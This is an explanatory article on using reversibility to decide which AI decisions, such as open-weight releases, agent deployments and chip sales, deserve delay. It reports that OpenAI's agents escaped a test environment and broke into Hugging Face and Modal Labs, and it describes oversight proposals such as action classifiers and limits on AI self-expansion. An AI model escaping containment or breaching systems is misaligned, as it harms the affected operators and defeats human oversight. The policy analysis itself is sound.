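# Reversibility as the Test for Which AI Decisions to Slow Down

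## What makes an AI decision reversible

The reversibility rule is a proposal that governments or companies delay only those decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that are hard or impossible to undo. Everything else goes ahead, and people correct the mistakes as they find them. The usual examples of decisions to slow are releasing a powerful model for anyone to download and deploying autonomous AI systems on a large scale. Many people who want to slow AI in some way disagree about whether this is the right rule.

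Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026 shows the distinction on which the rule depends. On 23 October the company began selling access to the model, which ran on Moonshot's own servers. Simon Willison wrote that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored the model at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and that Moonshot had promised to publish the full model by 4 November. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the files were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, by 5 November, and anyone could run the model independently of Moonshot.

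Until Moonshot published the model's files, it could block a customer, alter the model or switch it off for everybody. Afterwards it could still do this on its own servers, but not to copies people had downloaded. Under the reversibility rule, the October release on Moonshot's servers could go ahead at once, while the November release of the files would be a candidate for delay. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released the model, a change it could not have forced on every downloaded copy later.

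Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described much the same approach at a public event in August (transcript on archive.tw, 2026). Tang said international work on AI governance consists of "naming which harms are irreversible, and then fitting institutions around those". Whatever looks more reversible can be left to small-scale trial and error, and the better arrangements spread.

In Amazon's 2015 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, compared decisions to doors. Decisions that are irreversible or nearly so are one-way doors, and managers should make them slowly and after wide consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, because someone who dislikes the result can go back through, so an individual or a small group with good judgement should make them quickly. Bezos complained that large companies tend to use the slow process for every decision, which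 makes them slow and afraid to experiment. He added in a footnote that companies that habitually rush through one-way doors "go extinct before they get large", so few of them are left to study.

### Weights, hosted models and agents

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion weights, so a person who downloads it still needs a great deal of hardware to use it.

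Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, using a chat application or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download and change. For reversibility, the important line is in the middle of that list, where the weights leave the developer. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model (train it further for their own purposes) still do so on the provider's machines.

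Staged release means widening access in steps, with a check before each step. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), written by eighteen experts whom the Carnegie Endowment brought together, recommends it as a form of "precautionary friction" for models whose dangers could outrun the available safeguards. A release is fully staged only if the check could stop the next step. Moonshot's two steps looked like a staged release, but the company announced the date of the second on the day of the first. A developer can end a trial with a hundred testers or shut down a public hosted service, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

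An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or passing tasks to other agents, with little human direction. Its mistakes may therefore take effect before anyone has looked at them. Tang gave an example from OpenAI's internal tests, in which a group of agents set out to hack Hugging Face's servers. Tang thought the harm was probably reversible, since Hugging Face can in principle repair its own systems, but added that even a day or two out of service would have been serious if the target had been a hospital.

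### Revocable is not the same as reversible

A decision is reversible if someone can undo its effects with acceptable expense and effort, and soon enough to be useful. It is revocable if whoever made it can withdraw the permission or access it gave, whether or not anyone can repair its effects. For example, a council can revoke a demolition permit after the house has been torn down, but this doesn't restore the house.

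The paper *Reversible experiments* draws a similar line for nuclear energy, which it treats as a social experiment. It counts such a technology as reversible only if society can stop developing and using it and can undo its undesirable consequences. It finds that burying high-level radioactive waste deep underground fails this test, even though specialists have paid increasing attention to ways of retrieving the waste.

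Reversing a decision about an AI system may require undoing four things: access (who can use the system), copies (versions outside the developer's control), effects (harm already done), and dependence (the reliance people have built up on the system). The two releases of Kimi K3.1 Pro compare as follows.

| What may need undoing | Hosted on Moonshot's servers | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Moonshot can close an account or shut the service | Moonshot can shut its own service; people with the files keep access |
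| Copies | None outside the company, unless someone steals the weights | An unknown number, in unknown hands |
| Effects | Past harm remains; Moonshot can correct the model for all users at once | Past harm remains; users can ignore a corrected version |
| Dependence | Users lose the model on the day Moonshot withdraws it | Users can go on running the version they rely on |

Copies make the biggest difference to whether a decision can be reversed. Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can recall weights after release, because a hosting site can delete only the files on its own servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same judgement, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the phrase "no undo button". Offering a model only as a hosted service is a little less reversible than it looks, because a competitor can train its own model on the hosted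 model's answers (distillation) and keep that model after the original service closes.

The two releases differ less in whether their effects can be reversed. If a criminal used the model in October to write a convincing fraud, the victim's money is gone in either case. But a company that hosts the model can stop the next fraud by that route if it notices the misuse.

Dependence is the exception, since here the hosted release can be harder on users. Without naming the company, Tang described how it replaced its model 4.0 with model 5, partly because the older model could push people with psychosis deeper into it. Other users had felt that 4.0 understood them, and to them the new model was like "a mask made of human skin". Hosted providers are supposed to be able to make such corrections, but this one harmed some users. A company that can switch a model off in a minute may also hesitate to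 do so if its customers' own systems would stop just as quickly.

### What an irreversible loss is

The word "irreversible" is harder to define than the table suggests. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that, taken literally, it covers everything, because time runs one way and every loss is permanent. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, it loses the oil those years would have produced. A state can tear up a highway, but it has lost any other use of the land in the month it built the road. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends on how one describes it. Described narrowly enough, two weeks of hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro were as irreversible as the publication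 of its weights, and two weeks of delay would have been too.

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have two different concerns, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique.

The idea of irreversibility as lost flexibility comes from environmental economics. When people lack information and expect to learn more, it is worth giving something up to keep a choice open. Economists call the value of keeping it open option value, and an irreversible decision is one that removes the choice. In one of Sunstein's examples, a couple has reason to do far more to keep their options open before the wedding where law or custom makes divorce difficult than where divorce is easy.

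The idea of irreversibility as the loss of something unique comes from environmental ethics. When a species of elephant dies out, people lose something that no money or other purchase can replace, just as an artificial watercourse cannot replace a wild river. Sunstein claims only that such a loss differs in kind from an ordinary cost, not that unique things have infinite value, since people make trade-offs involving their friends and even their children's safety all the time.

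Sunstein thinks that lost flexibility fits climate change best and that uniqueness fits extinction. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also applies both ideas to public health, including avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics. Concern about lost flexibility is a reason to pay extra for precautions that preserve it, whereas uniqueness, on Sunstein's account, doesn't support any particular policy, only a certain way of thinking about what is at stake.

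Publishing a model's weights is an almost pure case of lost flexibility. The developer can no longer choose to keep the model private, but nothing unique has to be destroyed. Tang's fellow speaker Tenzin Yangtso described the other kind of loss, such as when a language, a craft or a relationship of care breaks off before institutions can respond. Yangtso said people might later rebuild it with more powerful tools and still not restore the living context it came from. A hosted service could cause such a loss as easily as a downloaded model could, and there might be no single day when anyone decided it.

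### A matter of degree, cost and time

Sunstein also doubts that a clear line separates reversible decisions from irreversible ones. They may lie on a continuum, where the useful question is how much reversal would cost. Even a lost forest can sometimes grow back, at a cost. A firm that buys a computer and changes its mind loses only the difference between what it paid and the resale value.

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) names the degrees of the scale, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end. Where a decision falls depends on how long its impacts last, what it costs to revoke, and how well something else could replace what was lost. Whether a replacement will do depends on whether people value the thing for its function or want that particular thing. When model 4.0 was withdrawn, model 5 was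 a substitute for someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet but not for someone attached to the old model, so the withdrawal was easy to remedy for the first user and impossible to remedy for the second.

Time complicates the definition of reversibility at least as much as cost does. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) read 996 scientific articles in full and found 91 in which the terms played a substantive role. Of those, 74.7% never defined them. Some writers used "irreversible" for changes that can never be undone, such as extinction. Others used it relative to a period that people care about, so a melted ice sheet might count as irreversible over a century but reversible over many millennia.

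Whether a change counts as reversible depends on the time scale used to judge it. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the panel's fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, it is irreversible if recovery takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest. Suppose a company deploys an AI agent to a million customers overnight and would need three months to undo the deployment. Under the older definition, the launch is irreversible because three months is far longer than a night. Under the newer one, a regulator who thinks in decades would call it reversible, but a hospital that cannot manage two days without its systems would not.

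Amazon's distinction between one-way and two-way doors leaves the same gap. In a later letter to Amazon shareholders, Bezos's successor Andy Jassy defined a two-way door as one where going back has few or no ramifications, and a one-way door as one where going back is quite difficult or impossible. A decision that takes six months and a good deal of money to undo fits neither definition. A manager can use judgment in such a case, but a rule that tells companies when they must wait needs a cut-off. Somebody has to decide how much cost is acceptable, how long is too long, and whose costs and time count. Buhr and colleagues think the choice of time horizon, at least for the environment, should be open to democratic deliberation, not just debate among specialists.

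Permanence alone is a poor guide to how much caution a decision deserves. Losing a wisdom tooth, to use Sunstein's example, is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. The released weights of a weak model can't be recalled either, yet Bateman and colleagues judged in 2024 that for the vast majority of models released up to then, broad public access had done no known harm that outweighed its apparent benefits. A rule that slowed down every irreversible decision, however minor the possible harm, would delay every hobbyist who uploads a small model to Hugging Face.

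## The case for delaying only irreversible decisions

In a talk on 29 August 2026, Audrey Tang divided the work of making AI safe into two stages. Before a company deploys a model, testers look for consequences that nobody could repair, such as biological harm or new cyberweapons. Once the model is in use, people find its other harms and the developer repairs them. Under this version of the rule, the company delays a release only for as long as the advance testing takes.

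Tang reached this view by comparing AI with earlier technologies. When factories and mines spread in Britain, the damage to children built up for one or two generations before the law limited child labour and working hours. People corrected problems with the internet faster. Someone with an idea for improving it could write a public proposal and build a server, someone else could build a browser, and the two could try the idea without anyone else's consent. Tang wants AI to improve this way wherever people can repair a mistake.

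Developers would still have duties after a release. Tang wants them to publish which version of a model is running, who authorised it and where people can appeal, and to repair reported errors within a set time. In the case of the model that deepened some users' psychosis, Tang found it hard to blame the researchers for failing to foresee the harm, but faulted them for how long they took to act once they knew. Tang also recommended a cord like those on Japanese production lines, which slows the whole line when pulled once and stops it when pulled twice.

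### The steps of the argument

Governments can make only a few careful decisions at a time. In 2015, an online consultation in Taiwan called vTaiwan took three weeks to find points on which Uber and taxi drivers agreed. Tang said that turning those points into law and administrative practice then took three years. In the United States, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, judged that neither the government nor outside evaluators were ready to test models before release at scale. If every AI product had to wait for such a test, testing the harmless ones would delay testing the dangerous ones.

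Many harms also become apparent only when people use a product. Tang believed the researchers in the psychosis case had no firsthand experience of the condition, so a longer wait before release might have taught them nothing.

Correction works well when mistakes are easy to undo. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out when companies should let AI act on software without approval, lists five properties to check, including how severe the harm would be and whether an attacker could influence the action. It ranks reversibility first because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". If a shop's chatbot promises the wrong refunds for a day, the shop can pay them, correct the chatbot and learn from the mistake.

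Governments should therefore delay decisions that cannot be corrected afterwards. A month's delay before a reversible decision mostly prevents harm that people could have repaired anyway, but before an irreversible one it may be the last chance to find a mistake. Even then, the delay is worthwhile only if someone can learn something useful in that time.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, give a formal version of this argument. They call a decision irreversible if they expect reversing it to be very difficult or expensive, whether the obstacles are physical, legal, financial or political. In their model, a human institution keeps the greatest power to change things if AI systems have no authority to carry out irreversible decisions, do not directly control critical resources such as weapons or energy systems, and cannot expand their own powers faster than a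 fixed rate without outside approval. This result does not require proof that the AI is always right.

The theorem is less impressive than it looks, because its conditions already give humans the final say over what matters most. Shu and Wei also expect organisations to weaken the limits to save time and money. But the theorem shows why the rule appeals to people who doubt that anyone can predict a model's behaviour. Under the rule, a regulator needs to control only a few kinds of power and can leave most of what a model does alone.

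The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that reversible mistakes will be corrected. Even a harm that is easy to repair gets fixed only if somebody notices it and has a reason to fix it. Critics add that many small, reversible steps can add up to a change that nobody can undo.

### Permissionless innovation and its exception

Free-market writers reach a similar rule through different reasoning. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer (2014) argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with any problems later. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance.

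Thierer worries most about benefits that nobody sees because a rule prevented them. He writes that commercial use of the internet was prohibited until 1989. The people who imposed the ban meant well and probably couldn't imagine what they were holding back, and online commerce took off after the ban ended. He also borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument against "trial without error", which is that delay has its own risks because a society that refuses to try anything until it knows the result never finds safer alternatives to its existing dangers.

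Thierer allows an exception, but his wording of it varies. The 2014 book describes American law as departing from the default when a potential harm is "extreme in character and poses a direct threat to physical well-being". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are very likely, immediate, tangible, "irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he speaks of harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

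Changing "or" to "and" matters a great deal because a harm must then have all five properties. With "or", irreversibility alone would be enough, but so would tangibility, and nearly every accident is tangible. The 2022 essay suggests that Thierer means something close to the narrower "and" version, since he applies the exception to autonomous weapons and perhaps to some police profiling, and says the vast majority of AI technologies are nothing like these. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* also joins the conditions with "and". It gives the example of drones flying just above airport runways, which might justify precautions when most other commercial drones don't.

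The narrow version has the advantage of not delaying harmless irreversible decisions, such as releasing a weak model's weights. But it excludes some of the cases that worry people most. An engineered pandemic might be catastrophic and permanent without being highly probable or immediate, so it wouldn't qualify under Thierer's spoken wording.

Tang and Thierer also differ over how to handle decisions that go ahead. Thierer relies on lawsuits, consumer protection and many agencies' existing power to recall products. Tang wants new public records and channels of appeal, because someone harmed by a chatbot may not be able to show which version they were using.

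### Two attempts at a procedure

Qien Huang, an independent researcher, has drafted a procedure for companies that ship AI systems. It applies to "irreversible operations", which are changes that permanently reduce a company's ability to correct a system within acceptable limits of time, cost, legal exposure and trust. Some permanently speed up important updates or weaken the means of going back. Others give decisions to components that nobody can inspect or stop, or remove alternatives, for example by making the company depend on one supplier. Many look like ordinary efficiency improvements. For example, a team that stops rehearsing how to restore the old version may discover during an emergency that its written plan no longer works.

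Huang proposes five controls that apply only to these changes. Under "slow authority", the company must wait before making the change, have two people approve it and record the reasons. A "rollback window" is a limited period after the change during which the company guarantees that it can undo it using a rehearsed procedure. "Tempo stratification" keeps the fast parts of a system from rewriting the slow parts. Engineers might make hourly updates to the software that runs a model, while changes to its safety filters wait for a weekly review. "Circuit breakers" pause or downgrade the system when warning signs reach a preset level, so that nobody has to argue about whether to do so during an incident. In the "adversarial audit", a standing team tries to get round the other controls, including by having an irreversible change classified as routine.

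Huang suggests a yellow alert when a company ships important changes more than three times as often as it finishes reviewing them, and a red alert at ten times. Attempts to restore the old version should succeed at least 90% of the time, and a success rate below 50% triggers a red alert. Huang calls these thresholds optional and provisional. The accompanying test used Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, so it can't show that three is the right threshold for an AI company.

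Only slow authority imposes a delay. The other controls mostly keep decisions reversible, which makes the proposal useful for decisions that can be reversed at first but not later. The rollback window makes no sense for published weights, because no company can guarantee that it could undo their release, even within the first hour.

*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes a "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" for governments. It starts from harms, whereas Huang starts from changes to a system. A harm is effectively irreversible if nobody can make what it damaged work as well as before within a period that matters for policy. A systemic harm must also damage trust or institutions across many decisions and spread through networks faster than any central authority can correct it.

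The Baseline then assigns each harm one of four responses. If people can repair the harm, ordinary product regulation applies. If it is irreversible but local, such as one person's ruined reputation, the company is strictly liable, meaning it pays whether or not it was careless. If it is irreversible and systemic, the company must build in safeguards beforehand, including traceable human oversight, limits on how uncertain a system may be when it decides, interfaces that slow users down, and records of where content came from. Job losses are left to economic policy, since a system that replaces clerks is working as its makers intended.

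None of these responses is a waiting period. Duseja uses irreversibility to decide when a government should act before harm occurs, and then asks for safer design. A company could comply without delaying a release any longer than it takes to build the safeguards. This is better than a simple delay for someone worried about lost benefits, but it depends on engineers knowing which safeguards work.

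### Six decisions sorted

The rule would slow an open-weight release, deploying a fleet of agents in a power grid, and a sale of chips abroad. It would let a hosted release, a change of persona and an age limit go ahead. Several of these six decisions are harder to classify than this suggests.

Open-weight release is the standard case for delay because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the developer gives up control of the model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that attackers can remove the safeguards after release, so evaluators have to judge the model as if it had none. But Tang opposes a ban on open weights, arguing that if everyone had to rely on three companies' restricted models to know what was true, the concentration of power would be irreversible, whereas a flood of disinformation would not. Tang's version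 of the rule therefore supports testing a powerful model before its weights are released and opposes keeping all weights private permanently.

A hosted release can go ahead because the provider can withdraw it. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the US government banned worldwide access to Anthropic's model Mythos in June 2026 and lifted the restriction by the end of the month. But withdrawing a model is too late if it has already helped someone make a biological weapon. Tang would therefore test hosted models too, but only for that kind of harm. Someone who considered only whether the release can be reversed would skip the test.

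A company can also go ahead with changing its model's persona, meaning how the model talks to people. It can't know in advance how millions of users will react, but it can restore the earlier persona if the change goes badly, as long as it still has the old model. The decision to slow down is therefore the retirement of the old model, which companies tend to treat as routine.

Suppose a grid operator wants AI agents to balance supply and demand and switch lines on and off. Shu and Wei count the shutdown of critical infrastructure as an irreversible decision and energy controls as a critical resource, so they would keep both out of the agents' direct control. The EU's AI Act similarly includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure in its definition of a serious incident, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*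 explains.

The risk of an irreversible loss grows with the number of actions. In Shu and Wei's model, if each action independently has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a one-in-a-million chance per action, the chance of at least one loss in a million actions is about 63%.

The operator need not delay everything the agents do. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts each action an agent proposes into five classes, R0 to R4, according to what people could restore or compensate for afterwards. By default, actions in classes R2 to R4 need confirmation first. An agent that only forecasts demand could start tomorrow, while one that opens a circuit breaker would need to wait for a person to confirm the action.

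Sorting individual actions into reversible and irreversible doesn't settle whether the operator could still control the whole fleet. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) treats a group of agents as reversible only while some authorised intervention can make a forbidden effect rare without giving up the service people need. Switching off every agent would fail that test if it also cut off people's electricity. In the paper's example, the agents' learning defeats interventions that used to work, and only a fleet that already had a gate on its actions remains controllable. The delay should therefore come before the fleet grows, while the operator can still build the gate.

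The rule also applies to restrictions on AI, such as age limits. If a parliament bars children under sixteen from companion chatbots and the ban does more harm than good, the parliament can repeal it, so the rule lets the ban go ahead without years of proof. This answers the complaint that the rule always favours companies. The British factories are a reason to use the rule this way, since Tang did not want another generation to have "a whole childhood spent inside the problem". However, parliaments seldom go back to old laws. Thierer's Technology Liberation Front essay cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% only once. An expiry date would make the age limit reversible in practice.

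Leicht and Phillips-Robins group the sale of advanced chips abroad with open-weight releases, because the government may have no remedy once the chips have left the country. If computing power runs short, they argue, who has it will depend on sales made months or years earlier. Chip sales are slightly less permanent than weight releases, since nobody can download a copy of a chip and the seller can refuse the next order. Leicht and Phillips-Robins favor few restraints on sales to allies and stricter limits on sales to competitors. They warn that officials who panic could alienate allies and keep more chips at home than the country can power.

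Thierer would probably classify the chips differently. In the R Street Institute interview, he calls attempts to limit computing power a "war on computation", and the harm from a single chip sale is hard to describe as immediate or highly probable.

### Classification, proof and time

People who accept the rule can disagree about what is irreversible. Tang calls a flood of disinformation reversible, while Duseja treats mass synthetic misinformation as a leading example of possibly irreparable harm, because many people keep relying on a false claim after it is corrected. Although both favour acting early only where correction fails, they would regulate the same chatbot differently.

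Someone therefore has to classify actions as reversible or irreversible, and proposals differ on who should do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns the job to an organisation's own governance body, which records its judgements in a table and keeps every version. It warns against relying on whether the database can undo an action, since people have already read an e-mail by the time the sender recalls it. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), on military agents, divides the work among developers, who build the classification into the agent, procurement agencies, who check that it is accurate, and national regulators, who set minimum standards for the method. Commanders then decide how much irreversible action an agent may take before a human must authorise more.

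The second arrangement has an obvious advantage when the developer wants to sell the product. The developer then has a reason to label its own launch reversible, and Huang's audit team would still work for the same company. But outside checks take time and expertise, which the rule is supposed to save.

The burden of proof matters most in unclear cases. Thierer puts it on whoever wants the precaution, so a regulator would have to show that a fleet of agents could not be withdrawn. That would be hard because the company holds the evidence. The precautionary principle puts the burden on the developer, who may have to prove that no harm will follow, which is often impossible. Between these two, a rule that delays only irreversible decisions could require a developer who says a decision is reversible to demonstrate it by withdrawing the system in a rehearsal, as Huang proposes for rollback. This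 is much easier to prove than safety, but it would still leave open who must show that the possible harm is serious enough to matter.

The rule also doesn't fix how long a delay should last, which depends on what people will do with the time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for Mythos, because software companies could use a private version to find and patch their own weaknesses. Defences against a biological attack, such as vaccines and stockpiles of equipment, take far longer, and a delay that ends before they are ready achieves little.

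A fixed period is easier to enforce, but someone still has to decide when it begins. According to AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, for example 60 days, before a company may use a new model to train its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees with the idea but wants the period to start only when the company releases the model to the public. He argues that a company unwilling to take the smaller risk of a public release shouldn't take the larger risk of letting the model build the next one. Amodei's version would let a company wait out the period without releasing the model.

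## The case for also slowing decisions that look reversible

Some people who want to slow AI think the reversibility rule slows too little. A decision that a company could easily undo on the day it was made can be too expensive to undo two years later. Thousands of decisions can each look safe but together make a permanent loss likely. The rule also doesn't apply to the overall speed of AI development, because no single decision sets that speed.

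### Easy to change early, expensive to change late

The worry about timing goes back to the British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know what the harms will be and can still change the technology. Early on they can change it but know too little, and by the time they know enough, change has become slow and costly. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Writers on technology policy call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

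Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, too many other things depended on cars. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) lists what builds up around a technology in the meantime, including infrastructure, routines and users' habits. Its example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people still use on computers even though, on the usual account, its layout was designed to slow typists down to suit mechanical typewriters.

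The QWERTY keyboard is an example of lock-in, a state that people could leave in principle but that is too difficult or contested to leave in practice. Anyone can buy a keyboard with a different layout, and no typist or manufacturer ever had to make an irreversible decision. A rule that delayed only irreversible decisions would therefore not have delayed any of the decisions that led to the lock-in.

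Something similar could happen to a hospital that uses a hosted model to draft its discharge letters. In the first month it can cancel the contract and go back to the old way. After two years it can still cancel, but going back would be harder if the clerks have moved to other jobs and the pharmacy's software relies on the model's letter format.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, because a regulator who waits for better information may find that intervening no longer works. Its example is a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool.

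This is a serious problem for a rule of going ahead and correcting mistakes later, but it isn't much of an argument for delaying launches. If governments had kept cars off the road for five years after 1908, they would have learned nothing about smog, because smog came from people driving. The dilemma supports slower growth after launch. For example, ten hospitals could use the model for two years before a thousand do, so that its faults show up while few people depend on it.

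### Ten thousand small risks

Small risks can also add up. Suppose companies make 10,000 decisions, each with a 0.01% chance of causing a permanent loss. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one permanent loss is about 63%. That is the same as for a million actions by the grid operator's agents, because the average number of losses is one in both cases.

A regulator looking at any one of these decisions would see a system that people can switch off and a risk of one in ten thousand, and would probably approve it. To keep the total risk below 1%, each decision would need a risk of about one in a million. No ordinary test can establish that, because a tester would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million.

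The formula behind this calculation, as Shu and Wei state it, assumes that the actions are independent given the state of the system. The actions of deployed AI systems often aren't, because thousands of customers may use the same model. The figures below show how much the result depends on this assumption. In the first three cases, the first decision has a 0.01% chance of causing a loss.

| How the 10,000 decisions are related | Chance of at least one permanent loss | Average number of losses |
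|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the same risk each time | 63% | 1 |
| People learn, and the risk falls steadily to zero | 39% | 0.5 |
| Dependence grows, and the risk rises steadily to 0.03% | 86% | 2 |
| All use one model, which has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw; with the flaw, each decision has a 1% chance of a loss | 1% | 1 |

The shared flaw lowers the chance of at least one loss from 63% to 1%. But if the flaw exists, about a hundred losses follow, perhaps all in the same month. A country that could cope with one hospital losing its records might not cope with a hundred. So an official who assumes the losses are independent would overestimate the chance of at least one loss and underestimate the chance of a very large number of them.

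The rising risk in the third row fits a process that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes, in which many modest disruptions weaken society's resilience until one event sets off a catastrophe. Supporters of the reversibility rule hope for the second row, where people learn something from every mistake, so the next decision is safer. Which row is closer to the truth depends on whether people learn from mistakes faster than they come to depend on the systems making them, and we can't determine that by arithmetic.

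The calculation also doesn't account for how bad a loss is. Croy criticizes Collingridge for arguing from the certainty of mistakes without asking how severe or frequent they would be. A 63% chance of permanently losing a holiday photograph is no reason to slow 10,000 decisions.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a series of reversible decisions could end in a severe loss. It starts with why economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well today. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't neglect people for long.

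AI could remove that need without any system rebelling. A firm lets AI choose its suppliers because the AI is faster and cheaper, and competitors that insist on close human oversight lose business. Workers stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, people have less influence as customers. Governments that raise most of their taxes from AI companies' profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare these governments with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to the people they govern.

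The firm could rehire its buyers at any point, so the reversibility rule would allow each of these handovers. But after enough of them, there may be few trained buyers left to hire, and the firm's competitors would still be using AI. Voters could demand a change in the law, but by then the government might depend more on the companies than on voters. Each handover slightly weakens people's ability to reverse the others, and Kulveit and colleagues call the end of the process "effectively irreversible".

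Remedies can make matters worse. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people have money to spend, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest limiting AI's autonomy and ownership of assets, but expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it.

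The argument has little direct evidence behind it, because no country has yet handed over enough work to AI to test it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds the process up but leave out the feedback that would hold it back, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and change their minds, and thinks the future could branch or reverse.

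That is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to leave the handovers alone, because people resist through strikes, votes and boycotts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those powers to fade. People would have to resist while they still had them. Jedlička thinks they may, because the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

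### The pace of development

Suppose a laboratory uses its newest model to write the training software for the next one. The model stays on the laboratory's servers and managers could stop the practice the same day, so the reversibility rule would allow it. But if every leading laboratory does the same, new models may arrive faster than anyone can test them, and no manager will want to be the first to stop.

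That was the concern behind *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signatories. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

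The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

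The employees who signed the open letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this is why so many could sign, since they needed only to agree that the option should exist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request. thezvi reproduces a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's. Because the signatories were self-selected, the numbers don't show what most staff believe, but they do show that many people who build these systems doubt that their own employers can slow down alone.

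Events the previous week had made the concern more concrete. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, the incident Tang thought was probably reversible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to strengthen its defences. A company can evidently stop for a while by itself, but the signatories worry about a longer pause, during which its competitors would carry on.

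Others wanted more than preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the statement played down the danger. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he argues that security measures will be futile once AI systems are seriously improving themselves. In September a group of state lawmakers asked the laboratories to work together on pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

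Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed one such tool in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

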